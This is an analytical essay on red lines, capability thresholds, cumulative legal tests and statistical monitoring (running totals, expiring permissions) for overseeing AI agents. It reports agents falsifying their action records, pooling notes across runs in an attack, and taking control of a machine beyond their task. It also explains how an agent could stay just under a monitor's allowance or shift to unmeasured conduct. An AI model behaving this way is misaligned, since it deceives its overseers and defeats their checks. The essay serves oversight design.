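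Capability thresholds bind the developer instead of the AI, and they apply even if a model never does anything dangerous. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) described them as part of "if-then commitments", under which a developer must delay development or release if it lacks the required safeguards.

He proposed five criteria. The ability should be connected to a plausible threat. The safeguards should be difficult enough to need preparation, because a developer can adopt easy ones immediately. The potential damage without safeguards should be enormous, which he took to mean a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. The description of the ability should be specific enough to guide the design of a test. Finally, it should be plausible that the ability will arrive soon.

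Two of his six candidates were kinds of help with chemical or biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for state programmes. The third was a dramatic fall in the resources needed for professional persuasion. The fourth and fifth were greatly strengthening a state's hacking programme and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws. The sixth was the ability to automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. He offered the list as a sketch and expected later analysis to change it.

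Karnofsky found the wording of existing company policies too vague to settle hard cases. Google's policy referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert, OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic's to whether access to a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe. Vague wording did little harm while models failed easy tests, since a model that couldn't answer basic questions about pathogens was below the threshold on any reading. Once models pass those tests, whether they have crossed the threshold depends on how words like "meaningfully" are interpreted.

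Karnofsky therefore proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making one. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a catastrophe in the real world. But no practical test would remain to show that it was safe, so he thought the developer should assume a strong possibility that it had crossed the threshold. This helps more with imprecise thresholds than with verifying whether a model has crossed one, because a model that recognised the test could do badly on purpose.

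### Five candidate lines

Both sets of criteria look different when applied to the smallest act that would count as a violation, as the table does for five behaviours that people often want to forbid.

| Line against | Smallest violation | Who would see it | Innocent acts that resemble it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Copying its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to one unapproved computer | The developer, if it monitors traffic leaving its network; perhaps the other computer's owner | Starting another session of the same model; making an ordinary backup |
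| Breaking into computer systems | Using a password it came across to open one account | The account's owner; the developer, if it checks the agent's logs | Authorised security tests; retrying a failed login; opening a badly protected folder |
| Self-improvement | Changing one line of the code used to train its successor | The developer's engineers | Fixing bugs; making software faster; saving notes for later sessions |
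| Deceiving overseers | Leaving one awkward fact out of a summary | Anyone who compares the summary with the logs | Honest mistakes; shortening a long report; writing fiction on request |
| Acquiring resources | Renting slightly more computing power than a task needs | Whoever pays for it; the company that rents it out | Almost any purchase or request for access |

The line against self-replication is the sharpest, because a working copy of the weights is either on an unapproved computer or it isn't. The files are usually large, so the developer has a chance to notice them leaving. The line largely disappears if the developer has published the weights, since anyone may then download them. It also doesn't cover an agent that trains a smaller model on its own answers or leaves instructions for other sessions to follow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pooled what they knew across hundreds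 of separate runs without needing to copy any weights. A ban on copying weights is worth having, but an agent could advance a long way before breaking it.

The same command can be routine on one computer and a criminal break-in on another, depending on whether somebody gave permission. That permission may be recorded only in a contract or an employee's memory. Anthropic's models breached real organisations during tests that were supposed to involve hacking, so even an agent trying to avoid unauthorised access could have misjudged whether it had permission.

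When violations are rare, most of an automated monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, one of which is a break-in, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of break-ins but wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent actions. It will raise about 100 false alarms for the one break-in, and reviewers may stop taking the alarms seriously. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one innocent action in 10,000, nearly half its alarms would be real.

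Overseers can get closer to that lower rate by redrawing the line as a list of computers an agent may contact, with all others forbidden. Software then only has to compare an address with the list. This is the equivalent of "not one toe in the water". The list will block some harmless work, and somebody has to keep it up to date. It also has to cover indirect routes, since an approved computer may pass messages on to an unapproved one.

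Self-improvement has no comparable break. Developers use agents to fix bugs in training software, then to design small experiments, then to run larger ones, and each extension is useful and only slightly different from the last. Karnofsky's threshold of "dramatically" accelerating research may be the right place to worry, but an engineer couldn't use it to tell on a particular day that an agent has gone too far. A procedural line would be easier to check, such as a rule that a named person outside the research team must approve any training run that changes the agent or produces its successor. Each approval would be a definite event, though approvals could become routine, as NASA's waivers did before the Challenger accident.

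A ban on deception requires overseers to judge intent, because a false summary may be an honest mistake. A narrower rule could forbid agents to alter or delete any record of their own actions. This rule leaves little room for partial violations, and ordinary work rarely requires changing or deleting these records. Many of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify their records, which would have violated the narrower rule whatever their intent. An agent could still mislead people by carefully selecting true facts, so reviewers would need another way to check its summaries.

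Zero is the only natural limit on the amount of resources an agent may use, but an agent that could use no computing power would be useless. Any higher budget is arbitrary, though easy to verify. People will be tempted to raise it a little whenever a task runs over, and its effect will depend heavily on whether it applies to each purchase or to the total. A more natural line would forbid an agent to hold resources in its own name, such as a bank account or a server that nobody else can shut down. Overseers could then recover whatever it used.

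The enforceable version of each red line covers only part of what people fear. None of the five narrow rules would prevent drift, for example, because people can come to depend on an agent without anyone breaking a rule.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international limits for AI, with means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its signatories included Nobel laureates.

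Some proposed red lines for AI repeat existing law. Breaking into computers is already a crime in most countries, and people can already sue over defamation. A sceptic could reasonably say that such red lines are ordinary regulation with a more dramatic name.

The group writing for the World Economic Forum gave a partial answer. Laws on human conduct mostly impose penalties afterwards, but a behavioural line for AI could also require developers to show before release that a system would not cross it. They might have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The group compared this with the guarantees that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear energy, but acknowledged doubts about whether developers could comply and whether current enforcement was adequate. If developers can't give such guarantees, a strict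 version of the rule would stop them from releasing the systems, and a lenient one would be close to ordinary regulation.

Other critics accept the idea of red lines but doubt that anyone will enforce them. Manheim, writing on LessWrong, supported red lines only if they were backed by enforcement, and complained that people kept drawing lines that "will go nowhere and can't be enforced". He compared this to a joke in which the managers of a reservoir call it "restructuring the baseline" when the water gets too low and they move the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down another five feet.

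An unenforced line can do damage by setting precedents, but even a weak line can help bring about enforcement. If several governments and developers agree in advance on what counts as a crossing, they have less to argue about when one happens, and each can respond with less fear of acting alone. The call also asks for enforcement, which answers part of the complaint, though governments will be hard to persuade.

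A red line can still be useful when a violation goes unpunished. Just after the violation, the violator may be unsure whether a response is coming, and a defender who acts quickly can offer restraint in exchange for a concession. After the Syrian government's chemical attack in August 2013, President Obama did not carry out the strike he had threatened, but Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons. Syria later broke the agreement by using chemical weapons again. After a serious AI incident, a government could similarly agree not to suspend a developer's work if the developer let inspectors in, but it would have to do so while the developer still expected a penalty.

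Another objection is that the list of examples left out the most important danger, superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses people as far as people surpass animals. Specific bans on weapons or self-replication might not hold back such a system. One of the people behind the call replied that governments also need lines for the systems that would come before superintelligence, and gave this as the reason for a line on self-improvement. The reply makes sense because a ban on superintelligence has a clear purpose but no agreed test, and a government that waited for proof would be waiting until enforcement was hardest. But self-improvement has one of the least sharp boundaries of the candidate behaviours, so the line meant to give early warning is also among the easiest to approach gradually.

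### Developers' thresholds under pressure

Developers already set their own lines, called capability thresholds, and OpenAI's most capable model reached one in 2026. On 7 August the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber ability. Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, according to *Path to Astra*, the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level. It began a limited release two days later, reserving the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

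OpenAI's first announcement matters because it concerns the burden of proof, which can affect how early a developer acts. Suppose a threshold is 50 points on an ability test, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. A developer that acts only when it is 95 per cent sure that a model is over the threshold will wait for a score of about 58. One that acts unless it is 95 per cent sure that the model is under the threshold will act at about 42. If models improve by 2 points a month, the second developer will act roughly eight months earlier, though both use the same threshold and test.

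OpenAI acted on a possibility, which is closer to the cautious rule. It also applied the label to its main new product, even though this brought restrictions. That is some evidence that the threshold had not weakened over time. But OpenAI wrote the definition, ran or arranged the tests and decided which safeguards were enough for release. A customer or a government could see that the company had declared a crossing, but couldn't easily tell whether the declaration was late. In Altman's terms, the line is hard for outsiders to verify even when the developer applies it in good faith.

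Unlike a ban, a threshold of this kind also permits a steady advance, because the developer adds safeguards after each crossing and continues. This is how an if-then commitment should work, and it avoids blocking useful technology needlessly. But the commitment works only if the safeguards improve as fast as the abilities they are meant to contain. If the developer judges each new set of safeguards by comparing it with the last, it can drift as the Challenger reviewers did, even while following its policy exactly.

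In February 2026, Anthropic changed what it would do after a red line was crossed, dropping its Responsible Scaling Policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new policy still contains commitments that depend on what other companies do. Charbel-Raphael, one of the organisers of the Global Call, pointed out that it commits Anthropic to match a competitor's efforts to reduce risk from highly capable models, and to delay deployment until it does. People can easily disagree about what counts as a match. After OpenAI paused some of its training in August, he accused Anthropic of "defecting" because it had not announced even a short, symbolic pause of its own. He thought a week-long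 pause would help make pauses normal across the industry. Anthropic did halt some tests and its riskier training environments that summer, which was less than he wanted.

There is a serious argument for a conditional pledge, but a line that depends on competitors has no fixed position. If a careful developer stops alone and a careless one takes its place, the world may be no safer. Promising to match others can also reward a company that moves first, since its precautions will spread. But the shared standard can fall even if neither company ever knowingly does less than its rival. Suppose each of two developers slightly overrates its own precautions, and so reaches only 95 per cent of the other's level whenever it tries to match them. After ten such adjustments, the standard has fallen to about 60 per cent of where it began.

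### Revision and erosion

Some revisions are necessary to correct mistakes in companies' first thresholds, which were educated guesses. Karnofsky noted that companies had published these thresholds quickly, without explaining how they had arrived at them, and he thought this better than waiting years for thorough research. But later changes are hard to judge if a developer never recorded why it chose a threshold, because nobody can check whether the reason still applies.

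A change to a red line is more likely to be a correction if it follows from new evidence about the danger. For example, a developer might learn that a test it relied on measures memory rather than practical skill, or that a new safeguard works against the threat. Evidence that the rule has become inconvenient does not show that the danger has shrunk. By this standard, Anthropic's change looks more like erosion than correction, because its stated condition concerns competitors rather than the risk from its own models. However, announcing the change gave critics and governments something to respond to, which quietly interpreting the old wording more loosely would not have done.

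A developer that moves a threshold a year before any model comes near it is in a better position than one that moves it the week a finished product fails the test, even if both give the same reasons. Schelling made a similar point about the Berlin Wall. When it went up, the United States tried to play down its obligations in East Berlin, but its statements weren't fully persuasive. He thought the wall would have been less of an embarrassment if American diplomats had prepared for it in advance.

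The direction of several changes can be better evidence of a developer's motives than the arguments for any one of them. If a developer's revisions were honest corrections, equally likely to tighten or loosen a policy, five in a row would all loosen it only about 3 per cent of the time. There could still be an innocent explanation, because the first thresholds were guesses made under great uncertainty and may all have been too strict. The developer could support that explanation by showing that it had predicted which thresholds would prove too strict, or by letting an outside body approve each change.

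Schelling wrote that commitments would be "worthless in the first place" if governments could undo them by declaration. He thought a commitment has force because backing out of it makes others less believable. If a developer drops a pledge, employees, governments and rival companies have less reason to rely on its remaining ones. An AI system that learned about its overseers from public documents could also conclude that the remaining pledges are less reliable.

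## Rules that count small steps together

An observer can learn more from five revisions that all loosen a safety policy than from any one of them. A cumulative test is a rule based on this idea, and it applies to the sum of many steps instead of to each one alone. Courts, governments and tax officials have used such tests against opponents who split a large act into small parts. They have mainly struggled to prove who took the steps and to decide which ones belong together.

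### Small attacks in the law of self-defence

The United Nations Charter bans force between states but allows self-defence only against an "armed attack", which the International Court of Justice takes to mean the gravest uses of force. In *Plugging the Gap*, Zweifach describes the gap between these two rules as a safe harbour for small attacks. On this account, the Charter's drafters left it deliberately because they put peace ahead of justice for the victim.

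Some victims have argued that many small attacks can add up to one armed attack, which lawyers call the "accumulation of events" theory. *Anticipatory action in self-defence* (Tibori Szabó, 2010) introduces the theory through Israel's conflict with armed groups based in neighbouring states. In March 1969 Israel told the UN Security Council that it had recorded more than 200 raids and firing attacks since the start of the year, which had killed eight people and wounded 61. It concluded that the total harm was serious enough to count as an armed attack, and from the repetition that more attacks were coming.

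The Security Council condemned Israel's air strikes and also rejected similar arguments from Britain, Portugal and apartheid South Africa. Politics explains part of this record, since some of these governments were defending colonial or white minority rule. But Tibori Szabó also found real concern about how large a response the theory would permit. A state that answers a single raid must keep its response proportionate to stopping that raid, but if it answers a whole series, it can claim that it needs to eliminate the source of all future raids, which might justify an invasion.

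The leading case arose in the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, an American-flagged tanker, and three days later American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. The United States called the missile the latest in a series of Iranian attacks that included mines and shots at its helicopters. The International Court of Justice (2003) found that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile. The judges then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Iran was behind every incident, and still found that the incidents, "even taken cumulatively", were not an armed attack. The missile had supposedly come from more than 100 kilometres away, too far to aim at a particular ship. One of the mined ships was not flying the American flag, and nobody had shown that Iran aimed its mines at American vessels. The evidence about the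 helicopters was unpersuasive.

The judges thus applied the theory without saying whether they accepted it. A footnote in *JUSTICE*, a legal magazine, cites the scholar Yoram Dinstein, who draws on several of the Court's judgments to argue that a series of acts can together amount to an armed attack.

Testing each incident separately before adding them up can defeat the purpose of a cumulative test. Suppose a state suffers ten incidents, and each is 70 per cent likely to be the work of the same rival. A judge who counts only incidents that are at least 90 per cent certain will count none. Yet if the doubts about each incident are independent, there is a 95 per cent chance that the rival was behind at least five. In the Gulf the doubts were connected, because Iraq was also laying mines and could have caused many of the incidents. After a mine injured ten American sailors in April 1988, searchers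 found other mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers, evidence the judges called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

Uganda had a similar problem when it claimed self-defence for its military action in the Congo. The International Court of Justice accepted that a series of attacks on Uganda had taken place, as *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* pointed out, but it found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved in them.

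### NATO and cumulative cyberattacks

In June 2021 NATO adopted a version of the accumulation theory for cyberattacks. Under Article 5 of its treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021) says that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in certain circumstances amount to an armed attack. A commentary in Defense One (2021) described the word "cumulative" as the most important change.

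The North Atlantic Council, where all the members sit, decides case by case. The communiqué doesn't specify a total, a period over which to count, or which activities count. The word "significant" could also mean that each activity must be serious by itself, which would exclude the smallest steps. This vagueness may make a cautious attacker more careful, but it gives the members little help in deciding when to act.

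The compromise of Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, was an early chance to use the new language. NATO acknowledged that Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had blamed China, but did not itself blame China. Under the communiqué, each member decides for itself whom to blame for hostile activity short of war. Thirty governments making that decision separately may never agree on how much activity to count against one state.

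### Projects split to avoid an assessment

European environmental law has a cumulative test that doesn't require finding an attacker. An EU directive requires authorities to assess the environmental impact of certain large projects before approving them. A developer might try to avoid the assessment by splitting a project into parts that each fall below the size threshold. Pouikli and Tsakalogianni (2022), in *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic*, use "salami-slicing" for splits made either before or during the assessment.

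The EU's Court of Justice has ruled against such splits several times. One leading case concerned a power line that crossed a national border, with less than 15 kilometres of it in one of the countries. The directive covered high-voltage lines longer than 15 kilometres. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the judges held that this country still had to require an assessment. Under their test, authorities must consider whether several projects together are likely to have significant environmental effects. The Court took the same approach to work on urban roads, as edie reported.

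A government can also weaken the directive by setting the size limit too high. Agence Europe's *Austrian environmental assessment threshold is set too high* describes a case about Salzburg airport in which the Court objected that Austria's limit was based only on a project's size and left out factors such as how many people lived nearby. Slides by JASPERS (2016), a body that advises on EU-funded projects, quote a case against Bulgaria in which the Court held that authorities must examine a project's potential impact together with that of other projects.

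The most useful of these rulings for AI overseers may be one about a building project in Vienna. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules on criteria that determine requirement to assess* reports that authorities may not grant permits for individual buildings in a larger development before or during its assessment. A developer therefore can't finish half the buildings while officials are still assessing the whole development.

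The test is weakest where people disagree about what counts as one project. English judges treat two developments as one if they are really "integral parts of an inevitably more substantial development", in the words of Local Government Lawyer's *When two become one*. In a case about a relief road and a housing development, the Court of Appeal held that a cumulative effect did not by itself make them a single project, although each assessment still had to cover their joint effect. Hawkins notes in *Case law when two developments constitute a single project* that the road's assessment had already covered it. Whether the parts count as one project matters most when each is small enough to escape assessment, because combining them may be the only way to require an assessment.

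The directive also requires only an assessment. Officials can add up all the effects, find them serious and approve the project anyway.

### Tax steps that make no sense alone

American courts have a more aggressive rule, the step transaction doctrine, for taxpayers who take a roundabout route to lower their taxes. Judges can treat several formally separate steps as one and tax the result. *Step transaction doctrine*, an article in The Tax Adviser, quotes the US Tax Court's example of a taxpayer who wants to get from A to D and stops at B and C only to change the tax.

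Judges can combine steps if the series meets any one of three tests. It meets the end result test if the taxpayer intended from the start to reach a particular result through the series. It meets the interdependence test if any step would have been pointless without the others. It meets the binding commitment test, which courts seldom use, if there was a legal obligation to complete the later steps.

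*True v. United States of America* (1999), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, shows how the doctrine works and what its limits are. The True family owned ranches and oil companies in Wyoming. When the family acquired five new ranches in the 1980s, one of its oil companies bought the land and traded it to a second for oil and gas leases. The second company passed the land to family members, who gave it to the family's ranching business. Owners can't deduct the cost of land as it ages, but they can deduct the cost of oil and gas leases as they use them up, so the extra steps saved the family a lot of tax.

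The judges treated the ranch purchases as direct purchases by the ranching business. The family admitted that it had always meant the land to go to that business, and an oil company had no apparent reason to buy ranchland except to pass it on. The family had a genuine business reason for the arrangement, which let the parents pay a larger share, but the judges held that this didn't justify treating the steps separately.

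The judges were less sure about a second set of deals, in which two family companies bought oil and gas leases and then assigned them to the family's oil producers. There was evidence that the buyers didn't know in advance which company would get each lease, and might have sold it to an outsider. Buying and reassigning leases was also an ordinary business. The judges sent this part back to the lower court to determine what the family had intended.

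So the doctrine works poorly against steps that each make sense alone, or that don't commit anyone to the next one. In *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, a U.S. Tax Court case, landowners sold three parcels cheaply to a buyer that had options on them but no duty to buy them all. Whether the buyer used each option depended on funding from Congress. The court treated the sales as separate and allowed the owners' tax deductions.

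### Which legal test suits an AI agent

Overseers would find a legal test easier to use if it didn't require them to prove who took the steps or that there was a plan.

| Rule | Proof of who took the steps | Proof of a plan or intent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation of events | Required, and often missing | The judges looked for signs that Iran had aimed at American ships | The victim may use force |
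| NATO's cyber statement | Needed in practice before members can respond | Not mentioned | The Council may invoke Article 5 |
| EU project splitting | Not needed | Not needed | Officials must assess the total |
| Step transaction doctrine | Usually clear from tax and company records | Central to the end result test, less so to interdependence | Officials tax the steps as one |

The EU approach fits best. A company could require that whenever an agent needs more access, a reviewer considers the new request together with everything the agent already holds, as though it were asking for all of it that day. If the reviewer would have refused the whole package, they should not approve the latest addition just because it is small. As in Vienna, the agent would get no further access until the review was finished. This also protects against drift, since the rule applies whether the agent, its users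 or nobody intended the total.

After an incident, investigators could use the interdependence test to ask whether a step was useful for the agent's assigned task or made sense only as preparation for something else. The OpenAI agent that took control of a machine to change the time on a post went far beyond its task, but for a recognisable purpose. If it had also stored a password that the task never needed, there would have been stronger evidence that it was following a longer plan. The test has the same weakness here as with the Trues' leases, because most of a useful agent's steps make sense by themselves.

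### A running total

Judges usually add up steps after the damage is done. Statisticians can add them up as each measurement arrives, using the cumulative sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory output. The test needs only a baseline, an allowance and a limit.

Suppose overseers count how often an agent tries to open files outside its task each day. They know the normal average and the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies. Each day they take the amount by which the count exceeds the average, subtract a small allowance for ordinary variation, and add the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, they set it to zero. They raise an alarm when it passes the limit. In symbols, the new total is

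max(0, S + x − k),

where S is the old total, x is the day's excess in standard deviations, and k is the allowance. With an allowance of 0.25, readings of 0.9, −0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 1.1 take the total to 0.65, back to zero, and then to 0.45, 0.70 and 1.55. None of these readings would attract attention alone.

If the agent's average rises by half a standard deviation and stays there, each reading adds about 0.25 to the total, which passes a limit of 8 after about 29 readings. An overseer who instead waits for a single reading more than three standard deviations above normal will wait about 161 readings. Both methods give a false alarm about once in 740 readings. The table compares them for other changes, assuming that readings are independent and follow a bell curve.

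| Lasting rise, in standard deviations | Average readings before the running total raises an alarm | Average readings before a single reading raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 740 | 740 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 336 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 161 |
| 1 | 11 | 44 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

A running total detects a small lasting change much sooner than a check on each step separately, but it detects a large change slightly later. Overseers should therefore use both, especially since an agent could take small steps for months and then a large one.

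The method needs something to measure. Computing power used, messages sent to other agents and attempts to exceed permissions are easy to quantify. It is much harder to quantify how far a summary misleads its reader.

The test also needs an accurate baseline. If the agent's ordinary conduct is 0.25 standard deviations above the recorded average, false alarms will occur roughly every 84 readings instead of every 740. If the agent was already overstepping when staff measured the baseline, the test won't flag that conduct later. If staff update the baseline every month to match the latest figures, a slow enough rise will never trigger an alarm, just as a reviewer whose idea of normal kept shifting would miss it.

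Finally, overseers have to trace the steps to one source. The Hugging Face attack was spread over hundreds of separate runs, so a total that started again with each run would have missed much of it. A total across all of the model's runs would be better. Pooling runs also makes small changes easier to detect. If an agent's average rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, a test on one run a day takes about 430 days to raise an alarm, while a test on the average of 100 independent runs a day takes about 29 days. The advantage is smaller if the runs tend to vary together, as runs by copies of one model doing similar work probably would.

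An agent that knew the allowance could try to stay just inside it, or push the total close to the limit and then behave well until the total fell back to zero. A running total therefore works better for conduct, such as attempts per day, than for possessions, such as the accounts an agent can use. For possessions, a fixed ceiling on everything the agent has gained since its first day is simpler and harder to evade.

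The limit also has to come early enough to be useful. In the earlier campaign of twenty steps, even a defender who knew everything had no reason to respond after the ninth, so an alarm at the tenth would have been accurate but too late to help.

### Small penalties and denial

Once the total reaches a limit, someone still has to impose a penalty, which is easier when the penalty is small. Small penalties can also deter more than severe ones if they are more certain. If an agent gains 1 unit from a step, a 90% chance of losing 2 units outweighs the gain because the expected loss is 1.8, while a 5% chance of losing 20 units only cancels it because the expected loss is 1.

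The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found penalties of this kind in communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed graduated sanctions among the features that long-lasting arrangements had in common. A first offence usually brought a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences brought larger ones. A small fine showed the offender that somebody was watching, and showed the neighbours that others weren't getting away with breaking the rules. The communities had other features in common too, so Ostrom's findings don't prove that graduated sanctions caused their success.

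For an AI agent, a small sanction could mean losing a tool for a week or needing a person's approval for each action. The loss has to exceed what the agent gained, or the agent can still benefit from breaking the rule. Some acts, such as copying its own weights to an outside computer, are too dangerous for a mild first penalty. An agent also may not care about losing a tool the way a farmer cares about a fine and his neighbours' opinion. Training the agent not to do the things reviewers catch would have more effect, but it might learn to avoid getting caught instead.

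Graduated sanctions may therefore work better on developers, who do care about money and reputation. A government that can only ban a model or do nothing will usually do nothing. If it could also fine a developer a modest amount for failing to report an incident, then restrict new releases after the third failure, it could respond to the first failure without showing that a catastrophe was likely.

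Maass came to a similar view about states. In *Salami Tactics* he turned his five conditions into advice for defenders, who should make responding easier, prevent irreversible steps, make steps harder to take, stay alert to repetition, and discourage hopes of further gains. He preferred denial (stopping a step from succeeding) and varied punishments to threats of war. A defender unwilling to fight over a minor interest could use sanctions or cyber operations, or seize something else the aggressor values. For Russia's western borders and China's maritime disputes, he thought Spanish Florida a better comparison than Cold War Berlin, because the United States has less at stake there than it had in Berlin. But he acknowledged that aggressors choose places the defender cares little about, and that the defender is least willing to spend money protecting those places.

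Altman recommended almost the opposite emphasis, on deterrence and reversal rather than defence. He also suggested that if China seized the largest of the Senkaku Islands, Japan could occupy the smaller ones that were still empty, instead of counter-attacking or merely protesting. The two agree that it is useful to have more than one way to respond.

Maass's emphasis on denial seems better suited to AI agents. A state can't garrison every island, but a developer can cut off internet access for thousands of agents with one change to its network. It can also make permissions expire. If each permission lasts 30 days and an agent gains one a day, the agent never holds more than about 30, and overseers don't have to confront it to take the old ones back. The agent has to ask again, which puts the burden of acting on the agent, as Maass wanted. Denial still fails when somebody misconfigures the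 network, as happened several times in 2026, so developers also need the ability to reverse a step quickly, as Altman describes.

### When alarms stop working

A test that rarely gives a false alarm will still give many if overseers apply it to many things at once. If a developer tracks 1,000 quantities a day with the test above, it should expect more than one false alarm daily even if every agent behaves perfectly. Raising the limit from 8 to 12 reduces this to about one every six days, but the test then takes about 45 readings instead of 29 to detect the half-deviation rise. A developer could restrict an agent slightly at the lower limit and suspend it at the higher one, so that the more frequent false alarms do little harm.

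People may still get used to the alarms, and reviews of an agent's full set of permissions could become as routine as NASA's waivers. Expiring permissions help because the agent loses power if a reviewer does nothing. But users who lose working tools will press developers for automatic renewal, which would remove this protection.

The most serious objection is that overseers can only add up steps they thought to measure. Before the Hugging Face attack, few people would have thought to count the notes that agents left for each other in a store for software packages. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks without triggering alarms, it may also shift from conduct that overseers count to conduct they don't, even without planning to deceive anyone.

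Overseers could count every action that isn't on a list of expected ones, but this would cause many more false alarms. They could also have people read a random selection of complete runs without telling them what to look for. If 5 per cent of runs contained some new kind of step, reading 60 runs would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing that step at least once. The readers would then have to recognise it as a step and add it to the list of steps to count before it became normal.
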